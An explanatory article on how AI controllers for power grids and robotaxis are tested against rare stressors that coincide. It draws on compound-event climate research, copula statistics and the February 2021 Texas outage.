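# Testing AI controllers against emergencies in which several rare stressors coincide

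## Controllers, stressors and compound emergencies

An AI controller is software, usually trained by machine learning, that runs a physical system such as a power grid or a fleet of driverless cars. While the system runs, the controller repeatedly reads its state and chooses an action. Before anyone relies on a controller, engineers test it under stressors, which are conditions that make control harder, such as a failed power line, extreme demand or a lost data link. Most tests apply stressors one at a time or draw them independently at random.

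In real emergencies, several stressors often arrive together, frequently because a single event, such as a cold front, caused them all. Examples include the Texas power outage of February 2021 and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many robotaxis needed help at once. Here, a compound emergency means any emergency that several stressors produce together, whether or not each would be extreme alone.

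### The control loop

Much of the research on learned grid controllers uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the entries and sets out the rules. A run is a sequence of grid states five minutes apart. At each step the controller receives the layout of the line connections, the power flow on each line, the output of each generator and the consumption of each load. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, shift production between generators or curtail it, and charge or drain batteries where the grid has them. It can also split a substation into two nodes by rearranging its internal connections. The simulator then computes the new flows and returns the next state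 with a numerical reward.

The job is hard because nobody can send power down a chosen line. Electricity spreads over the network according to physical laws, and when a line disconnects, its flow shifts to the remaining lines. The controller therefore monitors the loading of each line, ρ, which is the flow on the line divided by the most it can carry without overheating. If ρ stays above 1 for too long, the line disconnects automatically and stays out for a set number of steps, and the shifted flow may overload neighbouring lines in turn. Nearly all the competition entries act only when the loading of a line passes some threshold.

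In reinforcement learning, the controller is a policy π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training adjusts π to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. This expected value is an average over training runs. A combination of conditions that occurs in one run in a million hardly affects that average, so a controller can come close to the best possible value and still handle the combination badly.

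A driverless car runs the same kind of loop much faster, and it can also ask a person for help. *Advice, not control* (2026), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, explains that the company's remote helpers do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a question, a helper answers, and the driving software may use the answer or reject it. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to helpers in the United States and 250 to those abroad.

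All seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry use such helpers, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Several told the office that a car which cannot reach a helper in time will typically pull off the road and wait. They also assured the office that the software would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt this, citing a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a helper when it passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Tests should therefore treat the helper and the data link as part of the system, and count slow links and wrong answers as stressors.

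### What is in use in late 2026

Robotaxis are the clearest example of learned controllers operating among the public without a human driver. Waymo's service was open in 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

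None of the seven companies would tell the senator's office how often helpers step in, but California's regulator collects a figure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per thousand miles. That averages about 73 an hour across the state. In February, Waymo had around 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, a ratio that works only if the cars seldom need help at the same time.

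On power grids, by contrast, utilities mostly use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. PJM, which runs the transmission system across a large part of the eastern United States, has uses in mind including outage planning, forecasting and operator training, but its chief strategy officer wrote in October that the company was not talking about "autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan (2026), *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). One obstacle to going further is the audit trail. An expert told Wilden (2026), for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) raises the same concern about competition-style controllers, which can do well on benchmarks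 but must also produce recommendations that operators can audit.

Software that advises operators on switching actions has got somewhat further. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, that recommends switching actions to operators the day before or during the day. A survey by NESO, the British system operator, found switching optimisers partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. Only a handful of those operators had begun to use machine learning, and NESO found that the tools were not connected to the operators' live control systems. At both grid operators in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), staff still choose switching actions manually, based on experience.

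The best example of a learned grid controller in use outside simulators is in Switzerland. The national grid company, Swissgrid, has an AI tool that determines and fully automatically activates the control energy the system needs, meaning power held ready to correct an imbalance between supply and demand. Operators regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026). Swissgrid is using the tool as a pilot application and is still developing it. Controllers that switch lines and reshape the network by themselves seem to exist only in simulators, so nearly all the evidence about how they cope with emergencies comes from simulation. For driverless cars, there is also evidence from real streets.

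### The parts of a test

A simulator is a program that computes how the physical system would respond to each action. A scenario fully specifies what happens during one simulator run, including which line fails and in which minute, how demand moves, and whether the second failure comes before or after the first is repaired. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of scenarios and the scores people use to compare or approve controllers.

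Testers also have to decide what counts as failure. In Grid2Op a run ends in "game over" as soon as the network splits or any load or generator is disconnected, so cutting off one town ends the run just as a national blackout would. But human operators sometimes cut off some customers on purpose to keep supply and demand in balance, a measure called load shedding, and regard this as far better than losing the whole grid. A robotaxi collision is plainly a failure, but it is harder to classify a robotaxi that stops safely in the path of a fire engine.

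The simulator also limits what a suite can test. Van der Sar and colleagues note that in the competitions the environment handles voltage and the balance of generation and load. The controller's task is to keep lines from overloading, so a high score measures only how well it does that.

### Four ways for stressors to combine

Climate scientists have studied coinciding hazards for longer than controller builders have, and their vocabulary applies well to controllers. Brett, White and colleagues (2025), in *The growth in compound weather and climate event research*, trace how the definition of a compound event changed. In 2012 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change included three types: extremes that occur together or in succession, extremes combined with conditions that amplify them, and events that are not extreme individually but have an extreme combined effect. A 2014 definition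 required the events to be statistically dependent, which excluded cases such as two successive heavy rainfalls from unrelated weather systems. Most researchers now use a 2018 definition, which drops that requirement and covers any combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to societal or environmental risk.

The broad version suits controllers better. When a grid loses two lines, the controller must do almost the same thing whether one storm took out both or they failed independently. The cause greatly affects how often to expect such a double loss.

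*A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) sorts compound events into four types. The table gives an example of each type from weather and an invented one from control.

| Type | What happens | In weather | For a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | An existing condition makes a hazard's impact worse | A warm, dry spring depletes soil moisture before a summer heatwave | A line is already out for maintenance when demand peaks |
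| Multivariate | Several drivers or hazards jointly cause an impact | Extreme heat and low rainfall ruin a harvest | Cold raises demand for heating and freezes generators in the same hours |
| Temporally compounding | Hazards follow one another | A second heavy rainfall arrives before the floodwater from the first has drained | A second line fails before crews have repaired the first |
| Spatially compounding | Hazards in several connected places add up to one impact | Drought strikes several grain-growing regions in one season | Traffic lights fail across a city and cars in every district call the same helpers |

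The boundaries between rows are soft, according to the typology's text, and many real events fit two rows. Research has also covered the rows unevenly. Of the 388 compound events that Brett and colleagues catalogued from a decade of papers, 72% were multivariate, 12% temporally compounding, 4% spatially compounding and 3% preconditioned, and the rest were mixtures. Anyone borrowing methods from this research to test controllers will find plenty on simultaneous problems in one place, but much less on systems that were already weakened or on trouble spread over many sites that share one resource. Both are everyday worries for a grid or a fleet.

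### The N-1 criterion

Grid operators have long planned for rare failures using the N-1 criterion, which requires that any one line, transformer or generator can fail without overloading the rest. N is the number of components, and N-k means the loss of k of them at once. Grid2Op's basic rules are looser. Van der Sar and colleagues class them as N-0, with no failure anticipated, although later competitions added an opponent that attacks lines, which rewards more cautious play.

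N-1 takes little computation to check, because a grid with 1,000 components has only 1,000 possible single losses, compared with 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. It also made good sense as long as components failed independently. If a line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, it fails about once a year. Two such lines, failing independently, have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing in the same hour, which is less than once in 11,000 years. A large grid has so many pairs that some pair will fail together much more often, but most pairs are far apart and the grid can lose both. After a single loss, operators can also usually adjust the system quickly so that it could withstand another. Paying for enough spare capacity to cover every pair would therefore have improved reliability very little.

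All of this depends on multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. They are not independent if a single ice storm can bring down both lines.

### What a good score on single stressors can tell

An evaluation suite that applies one stressor per scenario follows the same logic as N-1, and it invites the same question. If a controller does well on each stressor by itself, how much does that tell us about several at once? The answer can be "little", and simple arithmetic is enough to show it. Take a grid with 10 units of generation in reserve:

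- A generator of 6 units fails: 10 − 6 = 4 units left, and the grid survives.
- Demand surges by 6 units: 10 − 6 = 4 units left, and the grid survives.
- Both happen together: 10 − 12 = −2, and the grid fails.

A suite made up of only the first two scenarios gives a perfect score to this grid, to a grid with 6 units in reserve and to one with 12. Of these, only the grid with 12 units survives the third scenario.

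Reporting margins as well as passes would help. Here a reader who knew that each run ended with 4 units to spare could work out the third line, because the two effects add. In a real grid, effects often do not add. Losing one power line changes the flow on all the others, so the harm from losing a second depends on which line went first. A combination can also be milder than its parts. If the grid loses 6 units of generation while demand falls by 6, the reserve is unchanged.

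Limits on the controller's actions are another reason why passing tests on single stressors doesn't show that it can handle them together. By default, Grid2Op accepts changes at only one substation per step. Suppose that two lines at opposite ends of the network overload in the same five minutes, and that rearranging a substation near each line would relieve it. A controller that passes a test on either overload alone must still leave one line overloaded for at least another step when both occur. If that line disconnects in the meantime, its flow moves onto the rest of the network, possibly onto the line that the controller has just relieved.

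## How rare stressors come to coincide

Rare stressors can coincide by chance, but a link between them can make the combination tens or even thousands of times more frequent than chance alone would. *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* sorts compound events by their pattern in time and space. The same pattern can have different causes, however, and the cause affects how often the stressors coincide and what a realistic test must include. The four main links are a common cause, one stressor triggering another, feedback between two systems, and a slow background condition that weakens the system first.

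### Four routes

One event can cause several stressors even if they don't affect each other, in which case dealing with one does nothing to stop the others. In the summer of 2010, an area of high pressure over Russia brought drought, heat and fires that covered Moscow in smog. It also blocked a low-pressure zone over Pakistan, where rain caused the country's worst flooding for centuries, according to an article from ETH Zurich, *Concurrent hot and dry summers more common in future* (2017). Stressors with a shared cause are more often close together. In *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events*, Ridder, Pitman and colleagues (2020) mapped 27 pairs of hazards worldwide for 1980 to 2014. Heavy rain, strong wind, large hail and high river flow coincided unusually often in North America, and the researchers suggest that severe thunderstorms cause all of them.

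When one stressor triggers another, the second usually follows after a delay. During Rio de Janeiro's extremely hot, dry summer of 2014/2015, residents installed tanks to store water. A severe outbreak of dengue followed, a disease spread by mosquitoes that breed in standing water. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* (Bevacqua, Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) links the extra tanks to deaths in the outbreak. Storing water was a sensible response to the dry summer, and a controller's sensible response to one stressor can likewise cause another. On a power grid, the most familiar trigger is a line that disconnects and shifts its flow onto a neighbouring line. If a test scenario starts both stressors in the same minute, the controller has no chance to prevent the second.

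In a feedback loop, each of two systems makes the other worse. Evaporation cools the ground, so when heat dries out the soil, the air gets hotter and dries the soil further. Slides by Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, reproduce an account of an experiment that tested how much this loop matters by switching off the interaction between land and air in a climate model. The tendency for hot summers to be dry essentially disappeared. The experiment used a single model, and whether the loop explains the whole pattern in the real climate was still an open question. Gas and electricity supply formed a similar loop in Texas in 2021. A simulator that models the grid but reads the gas supply from a fixed file cannot reproduce this kind of loop, however severe the numbers in the file.

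A slow background condition may do little visible harm until something else happens. Before the heaviest rains of Pakistan's 2022 floods, extreme heat had sped up glacier melt, the rivers were already swollen, and the soil could absorb less water than usual. The floods affected more than 33 million people, according to PreventionWeb. In South Africa, three dry winters in a row from 2015 to 2017 left water stores critically low. In a controller test, such conditions are part of the starting state. A storm tests the controller differently if two lines are already out for repair and the batteries are half empty.

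Stressors in a real emergency can coincide by more than one of these routes. In 2012 the Dutch province of Groningen came close to flooding when heavy rain fell while the sea was high. Bad weather can bring both, but the high sea also made the rain more dangerous. Ridder and colleagues explain that the high water at the coast kept the rain from draining away for several tidal periods.

### Two stressors that each occur on 1% of days

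A link between two stressors affects how often they coincide. Suppose stressors A and B each occur on 1% of days. The probability that both occur on the same day is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B on a day when A occurs.

- If A and B are independent, P(B | A) is still 1%. They meet with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 day in 10,000, which is about every 27 years.
- If B occurs on 30% of the days when A does, they meet with probability 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 3 days in 1,000, which is about once a year.

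The second pair coincides 30 times as often, although neither stressor is any more common. Separate records of A and B would look the same in both cases. In statistical terms, the two cases have the same marginal distributions, which describe how often each stressor takes each value when the others are ignored.

Ridder and colleagues call the ratio of the observed joint probability to the one expected under independence the likelihood multiplication factor. Here it is 30, and it could be at most 100, which would mean B occurred every day that A did. For stressors that each occur on 1 day in 1,000, the maximum is 1,000. So the rarer the stressors, the more the assumption of independence can underestimate how often they coincide. The factor can also be below 1. Extreme heat and frozen equipment never occur at the same power station on the same afternoon, so a test generator that draws them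 independently will sometimes waste a run on that combination.

Reliability engineers have long had this problem with backup equipment. Two pumps give little protection if the same flood reaches both, or if the same technician has set both up wrongly. The simplest common-cause model, the beta-factor model, splits each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both components, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. The probability of losing both is then about

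βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The two power lines in the earlier example, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, would fail together less than once in 11,000 years if their failures were independent. If β = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each line's failures come from shared causes, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is negligible. Both lines then fail together about once in 11 years, almost always from a shared cause.

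For larger groups of components, the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is often too pessimistic. The alpha-factor model uses separate fractions for causes that disable two components, three, and so on. Both models help an engineer decide how much backup is worth buying, but they are less useful for writing a scenario because they combine all shared causes in a few numbers. For example, an ice storm and a faulty software update might each disable the same two lines, but only the ice storm would also raise demand for heating and delay the repair crews.

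### Hot, dry summers and joint return periods

The best-studied pair of linked extremes is heat and drought. Zscheischler and Seneviratne calculated that summers both very hot and very dry occur two to four times as often as they would if the two extremes were independent, and up to five times as often in the American Midwest. This happens because summer temperature and rainfall are correlated, partly through the soil-moisture loop.

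Bevacqua, Zappa and colleagues (2022), in *Precipitation trends determine future occurrences of compound hot–dry events*, found much the same with a different method. They ran each of seven climate models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and looked at the three hottest months of the year for every place on land. They counted that season as hot if its average temperature was among the top 10% for 1950 to 1980, and as dry if its rainfall was among the bottom 10%. If heat and drought were independent, 1% of seasons would have been both hot and dry, but the average over land was about 3%.

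Engineers and planners usually express such probabilities as return periods. A return period is the average time between events, or 1 divided by the yearly probability. A hot season, as defined here, has a return period of 10 years, and so does a dry season. If heat and drought were independent, the joint return period, for seasons both hot and dry, would be 100 years. With a joint probability of 3%, it is about 33 years. If heat and drought always came together, it would be 10 years.

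If the two extremes were independent, 10% + 10% − 1% = 19% of seasons would have at least one of them, a return period of 5.3 years. With the observed link, the figure is 17%, or one season every 5.9 years. The link makes seasons with at least one extreme slightly less frequent, but seasons with both three times as frequent. A planner who counts only the seasons with at least one extreme could therefore conclude that the climate is slightly less risky than independence would imply.

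Many combinations of two stressors can have the same joint return period, whereas a single stressor has only one 100-year level. For heat and drought, the pairs of levels that are both reached or exceeded once in 100 years on average form a curve, from severe heat with moderate drought to moderate heat with severe drought. These pairs may affect a power grid quite differently, so an instruction to test against "the 100-year event" is incomplete until someone chooses a point on the curve.

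Official risk estimates do not always account for the links between stressors. According to PreventionWeb's *When environmental forces collide*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 100-year floodplain, which the national flood insurance programme uses, leaves out the dependence between hurricane storm tides, groundwater levels and rainfall.

Joint frequencies also change when the separate stressors become more common. In a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, Bevacqua, Zappa and colleagues project that about 12% of seasons will be both hot and dry by the old thresholds, four times the historical share. By then 96% of droughts would count as hot, so the link between heat and drought would hardly matter, and the frequency in each region would depend on whether rainfall goes up or down. Zscheischler and Seneviratne put more weight on the link, which they expect to strengthen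 if climate change continues unchecked. The two views are compatible. Both would lead a tester to revise how often each stressor occurs, but the second would also lead them to revise how the stressors are connected. Changes already visible in regional records come mostly from the separate stressors, though leaving out the link can still misdate when the risk began to change.

### Generators that fail together

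Power companies have detailed records of linked failures in their equipment. Grid planners buy extra generating capacity to cover breakdowns. In the standard American method, they calculate what share of the past five years each generator was out of action. They then treat that share as the generator's chance of being out in any hour of the coming year, regardless of the weather or the state of the other generators.

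Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019), in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, tested this method on hourly records from 1995 to 2018 for 1,845 generators in PJM's territory. In their own model, a generator is either fully available or at least partly out of action. For each hour, the model gives the probability that an available generator stays available as

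Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−βX)),

where X contains the temperature and the total demand in that hour, and β, which here has nothing to do with the beta-factor model, measures how sensitive that generator is to them. A second equation of the same form covers the chance that a failed generator stays out. The researchers could fit the model to 1,111 generators; the others had failed too seldom. For 69% of those 1,111, temperature had a statistically significant effect on the chance of failing.

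Most types of generator, especially those that burn gas or diesel, did worse in very cold weather than the standard method assumes. Nuclear plants were the exception. In very hot weather, every type did worse than assumed. Demand is also high at both extremes, so the grid has the fewest generators available when demand is high.

The researchers also fitted the model to data up to 2015 and used it to simulate the outages of 2016 to 2018 from the actual temperatures and demand. The correlation between simulated and actual weekly outages was 0.67, against 0.11 for the standard method. They found that planners using the standard method would have bought too little reserve for about ten events since 2000 and too much most of the rest of the time. That suggests planners might save money by modelling the link properly. In a follow-up study summarised by Carnegie Mellon University, Murphy, Lavin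 and Apt estimated that buying capacity by month or season could cut PJM's reserve margin from 26.6% to 22.9%, worth $315 million a year. They added that the risk from long spells of extreme weather needed more research.

In this model the generators don't directly influence one another, and each fails independently given the temperature and demand. A made-up fleet shows how their shared dependence on temperature can still produce mass failures. Suppose that 1% of days are bitterly cold, and that each of 100 generators fails with probability 20% on those days and 1% on all others. Averaged over the year, a generator is out on about 1.2% of days. If failures were independent at that rate, the chance of losing ten or more generators on the same day would be less than one in a million. In this fleet it happens on nearly every bitterly cold day, so on about 1% of all days. Yet the correlation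 between any two generators' failures is only about 0.03, which an analyst checking them pair by pair might well dismiss.

The model did worst when something other than temperature and demand linked the generators. It underestimated the outages during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and during the polar vortex, a severe cold spell in January 2014, when 22% of PJM's capacity was unavailable at one point. Some plants could not get fuel during the cold spell. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants* also reports strong evidence from Texas and the western grid that outages depend on one another according to the fuel the plants burn. Outages can therefore remain dependent after a model accounts for one common cause.

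Grid operators have begun to build similar models. PJM (2023) presented one with an example generator that fails more often in both extreme heat and extreme cold. It recovers faster in the heat but not in the cold, so it spends more of the cold hours out of action. Slow recovery makes coinciding failures more likely, because if a generator takes three days to repair, another can fail at any time in those three days.

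### Copulas and tail dependence

The made-up fleet had a correlation of 0.03 and regular mass failures, so correlation is clearly a poor guide to joint extremes. It averages over all days, and nearly all days are ordinary. Statisticians describe the full relationship between two stressors with a copula. As *Future changes in the risk of compound hot and dry events* sets it out, the copula C satisfies

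P(A ≤ a, B ≤ b) = C(F(a), G(b)),

where F(a) is the probability that A is at most a, and G(b) is the same for B. F and G are the marginal distributions. They turn each measurement into a rank between 0 and 1, so that a temperature higher than on 99% of days becomes 0.99. The copula then gives the probability of every combination of ranks. This lets an analyst model how hot it gets, how dry it gets and how the two go together as three separate problems.

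For emergencies, the important part of a copula is the corner where both ranks are close to 1. The tail dependence coefficient measures it:

λ = the limit, as u approaches 1, of P(B's rank > u | A's rank > u).

λ is the chance that B is extreme given that A is, in the limit as "extreme" is defined to mean rarer and rarer events. If λ is 0, the chance that one of A's worst days is also one of B's falls toward zero as the definition tightens. If λ is 0.25, even the very worst days for A have a one in four chance of being equally extreme for B.

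Two copulas with the same correlation can have very different values of λ. The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. If each variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then on days when A equals x, B averages ρx with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). For B to reach x as well, it has to be x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations above that average, which is 0.58x when ρ = 0.5. This distance grows with x, so the probability that B also reaches x falls towards zero. The same happens for any correlation below 1, so the Gaussian copula has λ = 0 in all these cases.

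The Student t copula starts from the same two normal variables but multiplies both by a shared random factor, which is usually moderate and occasionally very large. On the occasional days, the factor magnifies A and B together, much as a common cause would. A number called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how wild the factor is, with lower values giving more extreme days. The formula for tail dependence is

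λ = 2 t(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where t(z) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below z. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 with probability 0.127, and doubling this gives λ ≈ 0.25. Even with a correlation of zero, λ would be about 0.08.

The next table shows how the two copulas diverge as the stressors become rarer. Each entry is the chance that B is extreme on a day when A is extreme.

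| How often each stressor occurs | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | Student t copula, 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 26% |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

At 1 day in 100, the two copulas differ by a factor of about two, which may not matter much. At 1 day in 10,000, they differ by a factor of eleven. The Gaussian copula is still far better than assuming independence, and it is a common choice; *Future changes in the risk of compound hot and dry events* uses it for summers in China. That is probably harmless for moderately hot and dry summers, but for the rarest ones, the estimate depends too much on the choice of copula and too little on the data. *Copulas for hydroclimatic analysis*, a review of the method's use, warns that confusion about what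 copulas require can undermine risk analyses.

### What a 40-year record can settle

There are seldom enough data to show which of the two copulas is right. A 40-year record has about 14,600 days, so a stressor that occurs on 1 day in 1,000 appears in it about 15 times. With the Student t copula from the table, about four of those 15 days would also be extreme for the second stressor. With the Gaussian copula, about one would. The probability of exactly two such joint days is 16% under the first copula and 14% under the second, so a record with two would be almost no help in choosing between them. The evidence is even weaker because extreme days come in spells, and two joint days in the same cold week are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

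Seasonal extremes are even scarcer. If 3% of summers are both hot and dry, 40 summers will contain 1.2 of them on average, and there is a 30% chance that they contain none. The slides by Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues include an example from Kornhuber and colleagues, who studied a wave pattern in the high-altitude winds that can bring heat to several regions at once. In weeks with this pattern, simultaneous heatwaves in parts of North America, Europe and Asia were 22 times as likely as in other summer weeks. But the record, from 1979 to 2018, contained only three such triple heatwaves, two of them in weeks with the pattern. If one of those two had fallen in a different week, the factor would have been about 5, so the figure of 22 should carry little weight. The wave pattern is still a plausible common cause, and there is more evidence for it from pairs of regions.

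Climate models allow a more systematic check, because researchers can run the same model many times and see how much the answer varies by chance. Bevacqua, Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues did this with 100 runs of one model, each covering the same 31 years. For southern Asia, the share of hot and dry seasons ranged from 2% in some runs to 6% in others. For droughts lasting several years in central North America, a similar exercise gave estimates that differed by a factor of 12. It would take about 130 years of data to estimate the frequency of hot and dry seasons as precisely as 31 years allow for heat alone. Few places have weather records that long, and no power grid has such long records of its equipment.

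It is hard to deny that any fitted value of λ is a guess, because λ is defined as a limit that no record contains. Two analysts with the same data can defend very different values. Running a climate model for thousands of simulated years helps with the weather, provided that the model gets the physics of the extremes right. It does not show how a particular fleet of generators or cars would respond, which can change whenever someone replaces equipment or updates software. The evidence is also uneven across regions. Brett and colleagues counted 90 papers on compound events in Europe over ten years but only eight on Africa and six on South America.

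An analyst who refuses to estimate the link between two stressors and multiplies their probabilities is still assuming that the link is zero. That is usually a bad guess when the stressors are known to share a cause. An analyst who understands the causes can often make a better estimate without knowing the exact shape of the tail. Suppose a grid's operators can say only that stressor B occurs on 10% to 50% of the days when stressor A does. If each occurs on 1% of days, they will coincide between once in 2.7 years and nearly twice a year. Even the low end of that range is ten times as frequent as the once in 27 years implied by independence.

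## The Texas outage of February 2021 and the assessment that preceded it

In February 2021, severe cold brought the Texas power grid within minutes of a possible total blackout. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates this grid, which covers most of the state. Human operators ran it with help from ordinary protective equipment, and no AI controller was involved. The case is still useful for studying tests because ERCOT had published a set of winter scenarios three months earlier and investigators documented the emergency in detail, so readers can compare the scenarios with what happened.

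Most of the figures here come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The report also covers two neighbouring grids, so some of its figures describe a larger area than Texas.

### How the cold spread through the system

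The cold reached Texas on 8 February. Over the following days, gas wells began to freeze and ice on turbine blades stopped wind farms, but ERCOT still had enough generation. Far colder air arrived on 14 February. People turned up their heating, and at 8 p.m. demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW). By the next morning it was 4°F (−16°C) in Dallas, where the normal low for the date is 39°F (4°C).

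About two hours later, generators began to fail in quick succession, more than half of them because something had frozen. Often it was a sensing line, a tube of standing water that a power plant uses to measure pressure or water level. When the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading and the plant may shut down. One coal unit producing 577 MW was still capable of running but tripped because frozen lines made the water level in its steam drum look too high.

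Across the whole area, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the lowest that the owners said their units were designed for. Some owners did not know their plants' limits. Wind and freezing rain probably explain some of these outages, because both cool equipment faster than still, dry air at the same temperature, and nobody required owners to allow for them. If so, even a single tube could have frozen because several stressors coincided.

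From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of the 17th, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in Texas, equal to nearly half of the record winter demand.

### The night of 15 February

A North American grid should run very close to 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and if it falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. In Texas, plants may disconnect once the frequency has been at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes.

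ERCOT's operators ordered the first load shedding, 1,000 MW, at 1:20 a.m. The frequency recovered briefly, but more plants failed, and a second cut of 1,000 MW at 1:45 was too small. At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW more generation would have tripped, and the entire grid could have blacked out. Between 1:50 and 2:00 the operators ordered three further cuts totalling 8,500 MW, and the frequency rose above the limit after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Under Grid2Op's rules, a simulation of these events would have ended in "game over" at 1:20, when the first customers lost power.

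A test on single generator failures would miss several effects recorded in that night's log. One is that the frequency fell faster for the same loss of generation as the night went on. When a 133 MW unit failed at 1:18, the frequency fell by about 2.6 thousandths of a hertz per second for every 100 MW lost. When a much smaller unit failed two minutes later, the figure was about 4.4, because the remaining plants had less spare capacity to respond.

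The operators' own actions also used up some of their reserve. At 1:11 they called on large customers who had agreed to cut their consumption in an emergency. This reduced demand by 423 MW, but within five minutes it also reduced the reserve that such customers provided against the next failure from 907 MW to 391 MW. ERCOT discovered after the event that some companies had been slow to update the reserve figures for their plants, so operators were relying on partly outdated numbers. A scenario that gives a controller perfect measurements would be easier than the real night in at least this respect.

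Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW on the evening of the 15th and lasted nearly three days. Utilities try to rotate such cuts so that nobody is without power for long, but they had planned for much smaller ones. They also had to spare hospitals and police stations, and to keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic emergency cuts. That left too few circuits to rotate properly. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

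### The loop between gas and electricity

Gas wells bring up water along with the gas, and in severe cold the water freezes and blocks them. Gas production in Texas fell to as much as 70% below its January average. At the same time, homes needed more gas for heating, and many power plants had contracts that did not guarantee them fuel or space in the pipeline. Fuel problems caused 31% of the outages and other losses of output across the area, second only to freezing, which caused 44%.

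Load shedding then made the fuel shortage worse, which ERCOT had not anticipated. ERCOT decided how much demand to cut, and local utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. Most of the gas facilities that the investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so they were not protected from the cuts. Without power, they could not supply as much gas, which left power plants short of fuel and made further load shedding more likely.

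The importance of this loop is easy to overstate. FERC (2021) attributes 21.5% of the fall in gas production to power losses at gas facilities, including those caused by power lines that the storm brought down. Power losses already accounted for 18% of the lost production in the 24 hours from the morning of the 14th, and most of those hours passed before any load shedding. The share was only slightly higher, at about 21%, on the 17th, the worst day for gas. By the end of the 14th, 60% of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems had already failed or lost output.

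The loop therefore worsened a gas shortage that the cold had started. A simulator that left it out might model the first night roughly correctly but underestimate the severity of the days that followed. A controller trained in that simulator also wouldn't learn that cutting power to a gas compressor can reduce generation by more than it reduces demand.

### The winter assessment as a test suite

ERCOT published its assessment for the winter of 2020–21 on 5 November 2020. The trade press summed it up in headlines such as S&P Global's *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020). For each scenario, ERCOT subtracted demand and outages from the 82,513 MW of generation and imports it expected to have, to find the reserve left at the hour of highest demand. It treated a reserve below 2,300 MW as a sign that it might have to declare an energy emergency.

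The assessment varied three stressors. Extreme demand was 67,208 MW, which demand had a 10% chance of exceeding in a given winter. Extreme outages were 13,953 MW, which ERCOT described as the 95th percentile. Low wind reduced the expected output of wind farms by 5,279 MW. The table shows the four scenarios that FERC and NERC describe, and a fifth that ERCOT left out.

| Demand | Outages | Wind | Reserve left (MW) |
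|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Typical | Typical | 16,198 |
| Expected | Typical | Low | 10,919 |
| Extreme | Typical | Typical | 5,892 |
| Extreme | Extreme | Typical | 1,352 |
| Extreme | Extreme | Low | −3,927 (not in the assessment) |

The worst published scenario left a margin of 82,513 − 67,208 − 13,953 = 1,352 MW. Adding low wind produces a shortage, since 1,352 − 5,279 = −3,927 MW. The investigators reported this figure in a footnote a year later, but any reader of the assessment could have calculated it, because the assessment published margins and the effects of its stressors are additive.

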